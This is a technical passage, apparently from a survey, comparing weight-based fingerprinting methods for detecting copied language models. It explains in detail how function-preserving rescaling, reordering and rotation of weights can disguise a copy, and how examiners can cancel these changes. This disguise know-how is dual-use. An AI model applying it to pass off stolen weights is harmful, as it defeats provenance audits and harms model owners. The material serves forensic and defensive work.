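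The main test used 29 pairs, of which nine were related, 14 were unrelated and six tested pruning, quantization and other modifications. The related pairs had a mean score of 0.9949. The lowest was 0.9727, between Qwen2.5-7B and its programming version, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B. The highest unrelated score was 0.2288, between Qwen2.5-7B and Baichuan2-7B. These scores are squared correlations. The unsquared values are about 0.986 and 0.478, which narrows the gap between the groups from 0.74 to a still wide 0.51.

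However, each comparison uses only eight values per model. If those values were independent draws from a normal distribution, unrelated pairs would score about 0.14 on average, and roughly one pair in 3,000 would score above 0.9. The 14 unrelated pairs averaged 0.092, consistent with chance. But in the larger set, which used 64 singular values per matrix, four of the 90 unrelated pairs scored above 0.9, so real profiles evidently coincide far more often than random numbers do.

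The gap in the smaller test may also be somewhat inflated, because He and colleagues used the same 29 pairs to choose their final design. They compared different numbers of groups, and compared gate matrices with up and down matrices. More groups gave a wider gap between related and unrelated models but worked less well for modified ones, so they chose eight as a compromise. More importantly, none of the 29 pairs consists of two models of different sizes from one series, so the test provides no evidence on whether GATE can distinguish inherited weights from a shared recipe.

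### Ranking layers by their power-law exponents

Zhang and colleagues calculate a power-law exponent for every matrix, which gives a profile for each of the seven matrix types. They call the set of profiles a spectral signature, also known as the heavy-tailed signature after the theory behind it. They compare profiles using Spearman correlation, which is the Pearson correlation of the values' ranks, and average the results over the seven types.

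For example, the profiles 1, 3, 2, 2.5 and 10, 90, 20, 30 have a Pearson correlation of about 0.83. Their Spearman correlation is 1, because the four layers rank in the same order in both. A single layer with an extreme exponent therefore can't dominate the Spearman correlation. But where a profile is nearly flat, tiny differences can change the order of the layers.

In the test on 128 derived models, Zhang and colleagues assigned each model to the base model with the most similar signature. The few errors mostly involved closely related bases, such as versions 0.1 and 0.2 of Mistral-7B. The accuracy is impressive, but the task was easier than judging an accusation because the right answer was always among the eight candidates. This method would pick a best match even for a model that descends from none of them, so in a real case the examiner must decide whether the best match is good enough.

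The scores themselves are less reassuring, because an unrelated model can score nearly as high as a fine-tuned one. Fine-tuned versions of LLaMA-2-7B scored between 0.97 and 0.99 against it, while six models that Zhang and colleagues class as unrelated scored between 0.60 and 0.92. An examiner used to Yoon's scores might take 0.92 as strong evidence of copying. LLaMA-3.1-70B scored only 0.55 against Qwen2.5-72B, so the scores to expect from unrelated models also depend on which models the examiner chooses.

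The background may be high partly because training tends to give different models similar profiles. In the training run Zhang and colleagues followed, the exponents dropped in the early layers, levelled off in the middle, dipped again further on and rose in the last layers. If many models follow roughly this course, ranking their layers by exponent will give a similar order even when the models share no weights.

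For models of different depths, Zhang and colleagues keep the layers in order and search for the pairing that makes the two signatures most similar. When they compared LLaMA-3.1-8B with the smaller LLaMA-3.2-3B, the best pairing skipped layers 11, 17, 23 and 29 of the larger model. Earlier researchers had found the same pairing from the models' internal activity. The two models scored 0.89, while LLaMA-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B scored 0.77. The search also maximises similarity for unrelated models, so an examiner who uses it needs a separate set of background scores produced the same way.

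### Resemblance within a model series

All four methods give high scores to a model and its fine-tuned versions. The main difficulty is that models can also resemble each other because the same developer trained them in a similar way. The average Trace score for pairs of different-sized models from one series is 0.650, about twice the average for independent pairs.

The resemblance can extend to the next generation. Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 come from the same company and share some design choices, but they differ in architecture and training data. Chen and colleagues compared four pairs of models, each with one model from each generation. The Trace scores ranged from 0.310 to 0.588 and averaged 0.479. This average is between the averages for independent pairs and same-series pairs, so they treat Trace as a continuous measure of relatedness.

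In another example, the test by Zhang and colleagues gave a score of 0.92 for LLaMA-2-7B and the original LLaMA-7B. Meta trained the two models separately, but they are the same size and have similar recipes. Their score was much closer to those of LLaMA-2-7B's own fine-tunes than to those of most unrelated models.

The profiles measure how large the weights grow at each depth, which can depend on the initialisation, optimiser settings and data. A developer who trains several models often reuses all three, which makes these results less surprising. Tong, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *SeedPrints* that most existing fingerprints reflect training dynamics, data and hyperparameters, and emerge only after substantial training. They add that researchers have mostly tested fingerprints on fine-tuned models, where detection is considerably easier, and that this may create a false sense of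 safety.

Resemblance within a series can help identify who made a model. If someone released a model anonymously and its profiles were consistently closer to those of Qwen models than to any others, that would be some evidence that the Qwen team had made it. But any single pair gives only weak evidence. Qwen2.5-7B has a higher Trace score with 01.AI's Yi-6B (0.585) than with Qwen2.5-3B (0.574) or Qwen2.5-14B (0.522). Its score with Qwen3-14B is 0.310, lower than its score with LLaMA-3.1-8B.

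In a copying dispute, the same resemblance weakens the accuser's case. The accused developer can reply that it trained its model from scratch on a similar recipe, which it might have learned from published reports, open training code or the accuser's former staff. A Trace score of 0.6 is about as likely under that explanation as under any other, since it is typical of models from one series and one pair of unrelated models scored higher. A score of 0.999 is much harder to explain that way, because no tested pair without a shared base came close to it.

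But the test didn't include the hardest case, which is two models of the same size that a developer trained with the same recipe from different random starting weights. All ten same-series pairs differ in size or architecture, which probably makes their profiles less similar. The 0.92 for the two LLaMA models suggests that same-sized models can have considerably more similar profiles. Until someone measures such pairs with Trace, the gap between 0.930 and 0.997 only roughly indicates how far a match can be trusted.

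The methods' results also come from tests on different models, so they can't show which method is best. *SoK* (2025), a survey of fingerprinting for copyright audits, concludes that the approach's reliability remains uncertain, partly because there is no standard evaluation.

Chen and colleagues consider it a weakness if a method can't distinguish same-series models from independent ones. That distinction helps trace a model's maker, but a test for copying should give both kinds of pair low scores unless they share weights. AWM, one of the methods they criticise, compares the attention matrices more directly. It scores every independent pair below 0.01, nine of the ten same-series pairs below 0.09, and shared-base pairs at 0.997 or higher.

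The tenth pair is Mistral-7B and Mixtral-8x7B, which scored 0.667 on AWM and 0.868 on Trace. The high AWM score suggests that Mixtral may have inherited weights from a Mistral-7B model. A same-series label therefore doesn't rule out weight ancestry, and an examiner has to check each pair.

If nobody has disguised the weights, the simplest check is to compare them directly. Zhang and colleagues found a cosine similarity of 0.99 between the weights of LLaMA-2-7B and its fine-tune Vicuna, but only 0.01 between those of LLaMA-7B and LLaMA-2-7B, a pair that scored 0.92 on the heavy-tailed signature.

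## Rescaling, reordering and rotating weights without changing the outputs

A direct comparison of weights works only if both checkpoints store them in the same arrangement. Someone who has copied a model can alter the arrangement without training by making a function-preserving change, which alters the weights but not the model's outputs, apart from rounding. Some of these changes defeat a direct comparison without affecting the spectrum, while others alter the spectrum but leave a direct comparison mostly effective.

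Such changes alone don't indicate concealment, because engineers make them for ordinary reasons. Koike-Akino (2026), in *Neural Compression over Equivalence Classes*, searched for rearrangements that make a checkpoint compress better, and saved about 14 kilobytes on a compressed file of roughly 208 megabytes. *QuaRot* (2024) describes how to rotate a model's weights before rounding them to 4 bits. Li and Shen (2026), in *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers*, use nearly all the changes described below to line up separately trained models before averaging them.

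### Scaling whole matrices

The simplest change is to multiply one matrix by a number and divide its partner by the same number. For example, doubling the up matrix and halving the down matrix in a block of LLaMA-2-7B leaves the block's output unchanged. The same works for the query and key matrices and for the value and output matrices. Li and Shen also describe scaling every matrix across the model that writes to the residual stream by the same factor, which the normalisation step before each layer then removes.

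Uniform scaling changes only one of the five statistics, spectral energy, which becomes unreliable as soon as the factor differs between layers. If the up matrices of a four-layer model have a profile of 1, 3, 2 and 2, multiplying them by 2, 2/3, 3/2 and 1/2 gives 2, 2, 3 and 1, which has a correlation of 0 with the original profile. Multiplying the down matrices by the inverse factors keeps the model's outputs the same. Both Trace and the standard-deviation score of Yoon and colleagues correlate profiles of this kind, so a low score on either is not evidence of independence if someone may have disguised the suspect model.

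An accuser could also fake a match by rescaling the reference model's up matrices so that their profile matched that of any suspect model with the same number of layers. The examiner should therefore get the reference weights from a copy that the accuser could not have altered after seeing the suspect model.

### Reordering neurons

A neuron in a feed-forward layer is one entry of the layer's intermediate vector. Each of the 11,008 neurons in a LLaMA-2-7B block has its own row in the gate matrix, its own row in the up matrix and its own column in the down matrix. The layer's output is a sum over neurons, so shuffling them doesn't change it as long as all three matrices get the same new order, as *Symmetry-Compatible Principle for Optimizer Design* (2026) shows. According to *Interfaces and Modules* (2026), this holds for any nonlinear function that acts on each neuron separately.

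Reordering the attention heads also leaves the outputs unchanged, because the attention layer adds up the heads' outputs. Heads that share one set of keys and values have to move as a group. The entries of the residual stream can also be reordered if every matrix in the model is reordered to match. *SELF* (Zhang and Zheng, 2025) calls this disguise a permutation attack.

None of this changes any singular value. Reordering a matrix's rows multiplies it by a permutation matrix, which preserves lengths and angles just as a rotation does. All five statistics and the layer profiles therefore stay the same.

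Comparing the weights directly works much worse after reordering. When Thakur and Khoury shuffled the feed-forward neurons in the chat version of LLaMA-2-7B, its cosine similarity with the base model fell by 0.993, to almost zero. Reordering most clearly shows why an examiner needs something like a spectrum.

### Scaling neurons one at a time

Many older networks use a function called ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive numbers unchanged. Tripling a neuron's input therefore triples its output, so someone can multiply a neuron's incoming weights by any positive number and divide its outgoing weights by the same number without changing the network's outputs.

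A ReLU layer with two neurons can have the incoming matrix W_in = diag(2, 1), with 2 and 1 on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Its outgoing matrix can be the identity, I = diag(1, 1). W_in then has a stable rank of (4 + 1)/4 = 1.25 and a condition number of 2.

Now halve the first neuron's incoming weight by multiplying W_in by D = diag(1/2, 1). The new incoming matrix is DW_in = I, with a stable rank of 2 and a condition number of 1. To compensate, the new outgoing matrix is W_outD⁻¹ = diag(2, 1). The two matrices have simply swapped statistics. An input of (3, −5) shows that the layer still does the same thing:

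- Before the change, W_in gives (6, −5), ReLU gives (6, 0), and W_out leaves it at (6, 0).
- After the change, the incoming matrix gives (3, −5), ReLU gives (3, 0), and the outgoing matrix gives (6, 0).

The product W_outW_in is diag(2, 1) in both cases, because D⁻¹D cancels in the middle. Some fingerprints therefore use products of matrices instead of single matrices.

There is a limit to how far D can move the stable rank. If κ(D) is the condition number of D, which here is its largest scaling factor divided by its smallest, then

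stable rank(A) / κ(D)² ≤ stable rank(DA) ≤ κ(D)² × stable rank(A)

Labunets (2026), in *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training*, proves this for any invertible matrix in place of D. D stretches every vector by at least its smallest factor and at most its largest. The spectral energy and the square of the largest singular value are therefore each multiplied by a number between the squares of those two factors, so their ratio, the stable rank, changes by at most a factor of κ(D)². By the same reasoning, the condition number changes by at most a factor of κ(D). In the example, κ(D) is 2, so the stable rank could change by up to a factor of 4. It changed by a factor of 1.6, while the condition number changed by the full factor of 2.

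The bound also covers uniform scaling and reordering, which both have κ = 1 and so can't change the stable rank. For individual scaling, the bound gives the examiner little protection, because whoever disguises the model chooses D.

Rescaling a single neuron can greatly change a weight matrix's spectral statistics. In a random matrix with the shape of LLaMA-2-7B's up matrix, multiplying one of the 11,008 rows by 100 creates a dominant direction, which cuts the stable rank from about 1,580 to about 2.1 and raises the condition number from about 4.1 to about 156. Dividing the matching column of the down matrix by 100 keeps the outputs the same and hardly affects that matrix's statistics. An examiner would easily notice one enormous row, but moderate factors spread over all the neurons would be much harder to spot.

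Cosine similarity is much less sensitive to positive scaling than the spectrum is. If all the neurons start with weights of similar size and someone rescales them by factors drawn log-uniformly from 0.5 to 2, the cosine similarity between the original and rescaled matrices is about 0.93. With factors from 0.1 to 10 it is about 0.65, which is still far higher than for independent matrices. Thakur and Khoury found the same contrast in small ReLU networks, where even factors from 0.5 to 2 reduced the AUROC of a singular-value comparison from 1 to 0 but left that of cosine similarity at 1. An examiner should therefore use both measures, although someone who reorders and rescales the neurons can weaken both.

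### Which feed-forward layers allow neuron scaling

Few current language models use ReLU. GPT-2 uses GELU, a smooth function with a similar shape. Doubling the input to GELU doesn't exactly double its output, which is about 0.84 for an input of 1 and about 1.95 for an input of 2. *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations* (2022) works out which changes various nonlinear functions allow. ReLU allows reordering combined with positive scaling. *Interfaces and Modules* adds that GELU and SiLU, the smooth function in LLaMA's gated layers, allow no scaling.

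For this reason Thakur and Khoury tested scaling only on their small ReLU networks and not on their GPT-2-style models. It would be easy to conclude that large language models are safe from it. However, in a gated layer the nonlinear function applies only to the gate matrix's output. For an input x, neuron j contributes

SiLU(gⱼ·x) × (uⱼ·x) × dⱼ

where gⱼ and uⱼ are its rows in the gate and up matrices, and dⱼ is its column in the down matrix. The up branch is linear, so multiplying uⱼ by a number c and dividing dⱼ by c leaves the contribution unchanged, as *Same Function, Different Gradients* (2026) sets out channel by channel. If the up matrix has a bias, it has to change with uⱼ. *Dead-Direction Conditioners* (2026) points out that the gate matrix can't take part, because SiLU sits between it and the rest of the layer.

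LLaMA, Qwen and Mistral models all have gated layers of this kind, so neuron scaling is a practical way to disguise most models an examiner is likely to see. The number c can also be negative. Setting it to −1 for half the neurons leaves the singular values of both matrices unchanged but brings each matrix's cosine similarity with its original close to zero.

The neurons of a feed-forward layer can be reordered and rescaled, but not rotated into mixtures of one another. *GaugeQuant* (2026) notes that the weights can't fully absorb a rotation there. Koike-Akino combines reordering (P) and scaling (D) in one formula for gated layers, in which the gate matrix becomes PW_gate, the up matrix DPW_up and the down matrix W_downP⁻¹D⁻¹.

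These cancellations are exact on paper, but computers store weights with limited precision. Multiplying a bf16 weight by 3 may require rounding, while multiplying it by 2 changes only its exponent and loses nothing unless the result is too large or small for the format. Koike-Akino therefore scales neurons only by powers of two, and separates changes that produce no error in sampled outputs from changes with an error below a set tolerance. Thakur and Khoury accepted output differences of up to 0.0001. Tiny differences between two models' outputs therefore don't rule out a function-preserving change.

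### Query, key, value and output matrices

Attention allows more freedom, because no nonlinear function separates the matrices in each pair. To decide how much one token draws on another, a head multiplies the first token's vector x by its query matrix and the second token's vector y by its key matrix, then takes the dot product of the results. In a model without rotary position encoding (described below), the score is

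(W_Qx)·(W_Ky) = xᵀW_QᵀW_Ky

Replacing W_Q with SW_Q and W_K with S⁻ᵀW_K leaves the attention score unchanged for any invertible matrix S, because Sᵀ and S⁻ᵀ cancel. Similarly, replacing W_V with SW_V and W_O with W_OS⁻¹ leaves the output unchanged. Morrow (2026) gives short proofs of both results in *Multi-Head Self Attention is a Parameter Identification Mechanism* and shows that the query and key biases have to change along with their matrices.

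Each head in LLaMA-2-7B uses 128-entry vectors, so S is a 128-by-128 matrix with 16,384 adjustable numbers. If S is a rotation, the singular values stay the same, even for the full matrix of all the heads stacked together. Otherwise they can change almost without limit. Someone could choose S to make all 128 singular values of a head's value matrix equal to 1, which gives the matrix a stable rank of 128 and a condition number of 1 regardless of its original values. A difference in the spectrum of a value or output matrix alone is therefore weak evidence of independence when the suspect model may be a disguised copy.

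In most recent models, rotary position encoding leaves fewer ways to change the query and key weights without changing the outputs. It encodes each token's position by dividing its query and key into pairs of entries and rotating each pair by an angle that depends on the position. The rotation for the distance between two tokens then sits between W_Qᵀ and W_K, so S cancels only if applying S and the rotation in either order gives the same result. Tran, Bui and colleagues (2026), in *Functional Equivalence in Attention*, prove that, under mild conditions, S can then only rotate and scale each pair of entries. This reduces the adjustable numbers per head from 16,384 to 128. Older sinusoidal encodings, which the model adds to the input vectors, impose no such limit. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) adds that S can also mix pairs that rotate at the same speed.

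*GaugeQuant* ignores the remaining query-key rotations because they are too few to help much with quantization. The scaling matters more for a disguise, however. Each head still has 64 pairs that someone can scale independently in the query matrix and inversely in the key matrix, which changes the spectrum in the same way as scaling neurons. Rotary encoding therefore allows fewer disguises, but someone can still change the statistics of the query and key matrices. It does not restrict disguises of the value and output matrices, because it rotates only queries and keys.

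Heads that share keys and values must also use the same S. LLaMA-2-70B has 64 query heads in eight groups. Morrow calculates that, for a pair of matrices without rotary encoding, this sharing cuts the adjustable numbers per layer from 1,048,576 to 131,072. That is still far more than is needed to alter a spectrum.

Tran and colleagues' theorem implies that, under its conditions, this list of changes is complete for a single attention layer. They know of no complete list for a whole deep model, so an examiner shouldn't assume that every possible disguise is known.

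### Can anyone rotate the residual stream?

A more thorough disguise would be to rotate the residual stream by a rotation Q. Every matrix that writes to the stream would apply Q to its output, and every matrix that reads from the stream would first undo Q. This would change nearly every number in the large matrices.

Thakur and Khoury say that learned normalisation scales prevent this kind of rotation in models such as GPT-2, LLaMA and Mistral, and that they know of no widely used model without such scales. Their own lineage score would not work after such a rotation.

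Their objection is correct if the scales stay where they are. LLaMA's normalisation method, RMSNorm, divides each vector by a measure of its length before applying the scales. For example, the vector (3, 4) has a length of 5, and dividing by that length, for simplicity, gives (0.6, 0.8). Scales of 2 and 1 then turn this into (1.2, 0.8). Rotating the original vector by 90 degrees first gives (−4, 3), which becomes (−0.8, 0.6) after division and (−1.6, 0.6) after scaling. Undoing the rotation gives (0.6, 1.6) instead of (1.2, 0.8), so the model's behaviour has changed.

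However, anyone can fold the scales into the next matrix, W. Scaling the entries of a vector and then multiplying by W is the same as multiplying by W diag(γ), where γ is the list of scales. Folding therefore multiplies each column of W by the matching scale and sets all the scales to 1. In the example, if W was the identity matrix, it becomes diag(2, 1). The rotated vector (−0.8, 0.6) now reaches the next matrix unscaled. That matrix undoes the rotation to get (0.6, 0.8), then multiplies by diag(2, 1) to get (1.2, 0.8), the correct result.

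Ashkboos, Gennari do Nascimento and colleagues (2024), in *SliceGPT*, prove that rotating the residual stream of a network that uses RMSNorm without learned scales leaves its outputs unchanged, provided the embedding and output matrices are rotated too. LLaMA-2, OPT and Phi-2 models have learned scales, so they folded these into the adjacent weight matrices before using the result to compress the models. *QuaRot* describes the same folding step as normal practice. Thakur and Khoury are therefore wrong to treat learned scales as a barrier to rotating LLaMA and Mistral. A disguised copy of these models can keep the standard file format, with every normalisation scale set to 1.

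GPT-2 requires an extra step because it uses LayerNorm, which also subtracts the vector's mean. Ashkboos and colleagues fold the subtraction into the matrices that write to the stream, which turns LayerNorm into RMSNorm. *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) explains that this step is necessary because subtracting the mean treats one direction differently from all the others, so an arbitrary rotation would disturb it. The resulting model needs RMSNorm code to run, so this disguise would be easier to notice in GPT-2 than in LLaMA.

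The barrier does seem to hold for some newer designs. OLMo 2 normalises a layer's output just before adding it to the residual stream, so no matrix directly follows the scales to absorb them. An examiner can't fold them back into the output or down matrix either, because the normalisation step is in between. Gemma 3 normalises both before and after each layer, and only the scales from the first step can be folded into a matrix. Unless the remaining scales are all equal, arbitrary rotation of the stream would change the outputs of both models, though reordering its entries along with the scales would not.

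### Why the examiner should fold the scales in both models

Folding the scales changes the singular values, but rotating the residual stream afterwards doesn't. In the example above, folding changed W from the identity matrix to diag(2, 1), which lowered its stable rank from 2 to 1.25 and raised its condition number from 1 to 2. If the suspect model is a folded and rotated copy, and the examiner compares it with the reference model as released, the query, key, value, gate and up matrices will all appear to have different spectra. Folding the reference model's scales as well makes the spectra match.

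Someone could also move only part of a scale into the weights, for example by doubling some columns of the gate and up matrices and halving the corresponding scales. This is possible even in GPT-2, where GELU prevents neuron scaling, because it acts on a matrix's input side. Yoon and colleagues leave the scales out of their fingerprint, but that isn't enough, since someone can offset changes to the scales in the matrices that the fingerprint does include. Folding the scales into the matrices solves this, because the product W diag(γ) is the same however the scales and columns have been divided up.

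To fold the normalisation scales into the weights of a LLaMA-style model, the examiner works through each block, multiplying the columns of the query, key and value matrices by the scales of the normalisation step before attention, and the columns of the gate and up matrices by those of the step before the feed-forward layer. If the comparison includes the output matrix that produces token scores, the examiner multiplies its columns by the final set of scales. Gemma models store each scale minus one, so the examiner has to add one first. Models that use a single matrix for both embedding and output need two separate copies after folding.

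If the model uses LayerNorm, the examiner should also subtract each row's mean from the folded matrix that follows each LayerNorm. The normalised vector always has a mean of zero, so adding a constant to every entry in a row of that matrix doesn't change the outputs, but a large constant could dominate the matrix's spectrum. The examiner should likewise subtract each column's mean from the matrices that write to the residual stream, because LayerNorm removes whatever those means contribute.

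Scores from folded weights aren't comparable with thresholds from unfolded ones, so the independent models used for calibration need the same treatment.

Folding doesn't undo neuron scaling or changes within the attention pairs. After folding, only the gate matrix, of the seven matrices in a LLaMA block, has a spectrum that survives every change described here, because its neuron side can only be reordered and its input side can only be rotated or reordered. This is a good reason to count the gate matrix more heavily when results from the other six disagree. It also favours the GATE method of He and colleagues, provided that the examiner applies it to folded weights and recalculates the background scores.

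The table compares each altered matrix with its original. "Other four" means stable rank, condition number, effective rank and the power-law exponent. The last row assumes that the examiner has folded the scales in both models.

| Change | Where it is possible | Spectral energy | Other four | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scaling a whole matrix and inversely scaling its partner | Up and down, query and key, value and output | Changes | Same | Same |
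| Reordering neurons or heads | All the transformers discussed here | Same | Same | Near 0 |
| Scaling neurons by positive factors | ReLU layers; up and down matrices of gated layers | Changes | Change | Lower, but often well above 0 |
| Any invertible change to query and key | Models without rotary encoding | Changes | Change | Can be near 0 |
| Scaling pairs of entries in query and key | Models with or without rotary encoding | Changes | Change | Lower, but often well above 0 |
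| Rotating pairs of entries in query and key | Models with or without rotary encoding | Same | Same | Can be near 0 |
| Rotating value and output within a head | Models with or without rotary encoding | Same | Same | Can be near 0 |
| Any other invertible change to value and output | Models with or without rotary encoding | Changes | Usually change | Can be near 0 |
| Moving normalisation scales into the next matrix | Models that normalise before each layer | Changes, unless both models are folded | Change, unless both models are folded | Lower, unless both models are folded |
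| Rotating the residual stream | Models that normalise only before each layer | Same | Same | Near 0 |

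## Fingerprints that cancel such changes

Someone who disguises a model without changing its outputs has to undo in one matrix what they did to its partner. An examiner can therefore multiply the two matrices, which cancels the change and leaves the product's spectrum the same as before the disguise.

For the value and output matrices, the disguised pair is SW_V and W_OS⁻¹, and

(W_OS⁻¹)(SW_V) = W_OW_V

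Suppose W_V = diag(2, 1) and W_O = diag(1, 3). Choosing S = diag(10, 1/2) turns them into diag(20, 1/2) and diag(1/10, 6). The stable rank of the value matrix falls from 1.25 to almost exactly 1, but the product stays diag(2, 3). The query-key product, W_QᵀW_K, cancels such changes in the same way. Reordering the heads changes neither product, because each is a sum over heads.

Comparing spectra also protects against rotation of the residual stream, because a rotation Q turns a product M into QMQᵀ, which has different entries but the same singular values. Normalisation scales don't cancel, because they are applied outside the product W_OW_V. Moving them into the weights turns the product into W_OW_V diag(γ), so the examiner still has to fold the scales into the weights of both models before multiplying.

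### GhostSpec

*Ghost in the Transformer* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) applies this remedy to attention. Its method, GhostSpec, calculates the singular values of the query-key and value-output products in every layer. It leaves out the feed-forward matrices because they are larger and upcycling often replaces them with experts.

GhostSpec compares only the largest singular values, which Wang and colleagues expect to change least in fine-tuning. To compare two spectra, it calculates the effective rank of each, takes the lower of the two, and keeps that many values from both. It then rescales each list to run from 1 down to 0 and takes the mean squared difference. For example, if it keeps three values, the spectra 4, 2, 1 and 4, 3, 1 become 1, 0.33, 0 and 1, 0.67, 0, and the distance is 0.037. The distance between two layers is the average of the distances for the two products.

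Rescaling removes differences in the overall size of the weights, since someone disguising a copied model could easily create them. It also hides some real differences. For example, the spectra 4, 3, 2 and 3, 2, 1 both become 1, 0.5, 0, so the distance between them is zero.

If the models have different depths, GhostSpec matches each layer of the shallower model to a layer of the deeper one, keeping the layers in order. It chooses the matching that minimizes the sum of the distances between matched layers plus a penalty of 0.002 for every layer skipped between matches. Wang and colleagues tested this on five derivatives of LLaMA-2-7B and two unrelated models, all with different depths from LLaMA-2-7B. The average score of the derivatives was 0.919 higher than that of the unrelated models. Without the penalty, the gap was 0.921, so the penalty doesn't seem to help.

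The final distance d is the average over the matched layers, and GhostSpec converts it to a similarity score:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(1000(d − 0.00371)))

Identical models score 0.976 rather than 1, because the denominator contains a small term even when d = 0. Wang and colleagues class two models as related if they score above 0.85, which means a distance below about 0.0020.

A simpler version, GhostSpec-corr, averages the rescaled singular values within each layer to get a layer profile for each product. It compares the profiles using distance correlation, which ranges from 0 to 1 and also detects nonlinear relationships. Its threshold is 0.61.

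The conference paper describes a test set of 55 pairs, built around LLaMA-2-7B and Mistral-7B, while the extended version reports 63. Wang and colleagues measured accuracy by F1 score, which penalises both missed copies and false accusations. The main version of the method scored 0.987 and GhostSpec-corr scored 0.973, which correspond to one and two errors respectively. Both scores are somewhat inflated because Wang and colleagues chose each threshold to maximise F1 on the same pairs. F1 is also generous here because most of the pairs are related, so calling every pair related would score about 0.83.

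With the thresholds fixed, both versions correctly classified 12 new pairs involving Qwen2.5 models with 3 billion and 32 billion weights. GhostSpec-corr gave one unrelated pair, Qwen2.5-3B and MiniMA-3B, a score of 0.6097, barely below its threshold of 0.61.

The remedy worked when Wang and colleagues disguised the chat version of LLaMA-2-7B by scaling and rearranging its weights. The model still received the maximum GhostSpec score of 0.976, but the score fell to 0.259 when they calculated it from the four individual attention matrices.

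GhostSpec is weaker at ruling out unrelated models. In a comparison of eight models, Wang and colleagues found a score of 0.78 for LLaMA-2-13B and Qwen1.5-14B, which come from Meta and Alibaba, and 0.87 for Qwen2.5-14B and its programming version. The corresponding distances are about 0.0024 and 0.0018, so the unrelated pair is only slightly further apart than the model and its derivative. The unrelated models have the same number of layers and the same vector size, which may partly explain this. Models with similar designs can still have similar spectra after GhostSpec cancels the changes used to disguise a copy.

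Wang and colleagues also tried the up and down matrices, but they used the spectrum of each matrix rather than that of the product. Rescaling the neurons would change those scores. Yi-1.5-6B scored 0.59 against LLaMA-2-7B, although Wang and colleagues describe the unrelated models' scores as near zero.

### SELF

Zhang and Zheng's method, SELF, uses the eigenvalues of the same two products as well as their singular values. An eigenvalue is the factor by which a square matrix multiplies a vector whose direction it leaves unchanged or exactly reverses. Eigenvalues can also be complex numbers. A matrix's eigenvalues can differ greatly from its singular values. The shear described earlier has singular values of 1.618 and 0.618, but both of its eigenvalues are 1.

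Zhang and Zheng calculate the eigenvalues from the products in reverse order, W_QW_Kᵀ and W_VW_O. A disguise turns W_VW_O into SW_VW_OS⁻¹, which has the same eigenvalues. Reversing the order of a product doesn't change its non-zero eigenvalues, so W_OW_V has the same non-zero eigenvalues too. SELF therefore measures the same two matrices in two ways, and a rotation of the residual stream changes neither measurement.

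Eigenvalues can be less stable than singular values. Weyl's inequality limits how far a small change to a matrix can move a singular value. For eigenvalues, that limit is multiplied by a condition number, which can be large.

SELF keeps the 256 largest singular values and the 256 largest eigenvalues of each product in the first eight layers, a total of 8,192 numbers per model. In models whose query heads share keys and values, such as Qwen2.5-7B, Zhang and Zheng repeat the shared weights until the matrices' sizes match.

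They then train a small neural network, SimNet, to recognise models related to one reference model. They train it on the reference model, one model fine-tuned from it, three unrelated models, and altered copies of each. SimNet gives a suspect model a score between 0 and 1, and a score above 0.5 indicates a possible copy.

The main test used LLaMA-2-7B and Qwen2.5-7B as reference models. Every derivative scored above 0.96. The highest score for an unrelated model was 0.290 against LLaMA-2-7B and 0.016 against Qwen2.5-7B. Three of the ten unrelated models in each test were also in SimNet's training set, as was one of the derivatives. That leaves only seven unrelated models per reference, a small sample for measuring how often the method would lead to a false accusation of copying.

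Some of the altered training copies contain random noise with a standard deviation of 1 or 10, while typical weights are around 0.02, so little of the original model is left. A noisy LLaMA-2-7B and a noisy MPT-7B, an unrelated model of the same width, would have almost identical fingerprints, yet SimNet is trained to classify the first as related and the second as unrelated.

Without SimNet, the fingerprints still separated related pairs of models from unrelated ones. Zhang and Zheng measured the straight-line distance between fingerprints, and the closest unrelated pair was 0.33 further apart than the most distant related pair. With singular values alone, this margin fell to 0.15, so the eigenvalues add information. The choice of layers mattered even more. With the middle or last eight layers, the margin was negative, so some unrelated pairs were closer than some related ones.

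Zhang and Zheng regard SELF's result on FuseLLM-7B as a failure. The model's developers started with LLaMA-2-7B and trained it on the outputs of OpenLLaMA and MPT-7B. SELF gave it a score of 0.995 against LLaMA-2-7B but only 0.017 and 0.005 against the other two. All three scores are correct for an examiner looking for weight ancestry, because distillation passes on no weights.

Zhang and Zheng present SELF as immune to false claims by an accuser, because its score doesn't depend on any input text. But they have the model's owner train SimNet, and the owner could choose training examples that make an accusation more likely to succeed. A neutral examiner should train SimNet or use the plain distance without it.

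### HuRef and AWM

A spectrum omits the directions in which a matrix stretches space. Other methods keep some of that information, which makes chance matches much less likely.

One of the earliest for language models is HuRef, from 2024. Zeng, Wang and colleagues, in *HuRef*, set out to identify a base model even after someone has changed its weights and claimed to have trained it from scratch. HuRef uses the embeddings of several thousand chosen tokens. If E is a table with one row per token, one of its three terms is

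E W_QᵀW_K Eᵀ

The other terms use the value-output product and the feed-forward product in the same way. Changes within each pair of matrices cancel as before. A rotation of the residual stream also cancels, because it rotates the embeddings too. HuRef compares the terms using cosine similarity and can turn them into an image so people can see the resemblance.

The weakness is that someone has to choose the tokens, and an accuser could choose ones that make unrelated models look alike. Zhang and Zheng demonstrated this with LLaMA-2-7B and the unrelated Qwen1.5-7B. They started with random token lists, then repeatedly kept the lists that made the two models look most alike and mixed and mutated them. After 100 rounds, the similarity of the models' feature vectors rose from 28% to 95%, and the images looked alike. The attack wouldn't work if a neutral examiner chose the tokens.

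*AWM* (Zeng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses the whole shared vocabulary, so it doesn't have to choose tokens. It first checks whether someone has reordered the entries of the residual stream. Each column of a model's embedding table corresponds to one entry, so AWM calculates the cosine similarity between every column of one model's table and every column of the other's. A linear assignment algorithm then finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest total absolute similarity. If a matched pair has a negative similarity, AWM flips that entry's sign.

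Once the entries match, AWM compares each layer's query and key matrices separately using CKA, the similarity measure that GATE also uses. This amounts to comparing W_QᵀW_Q between the models, so any rotation within the heads cancels. The final score is the average over all layers. If the models have different depths, a second linear assignment pairs their layers.

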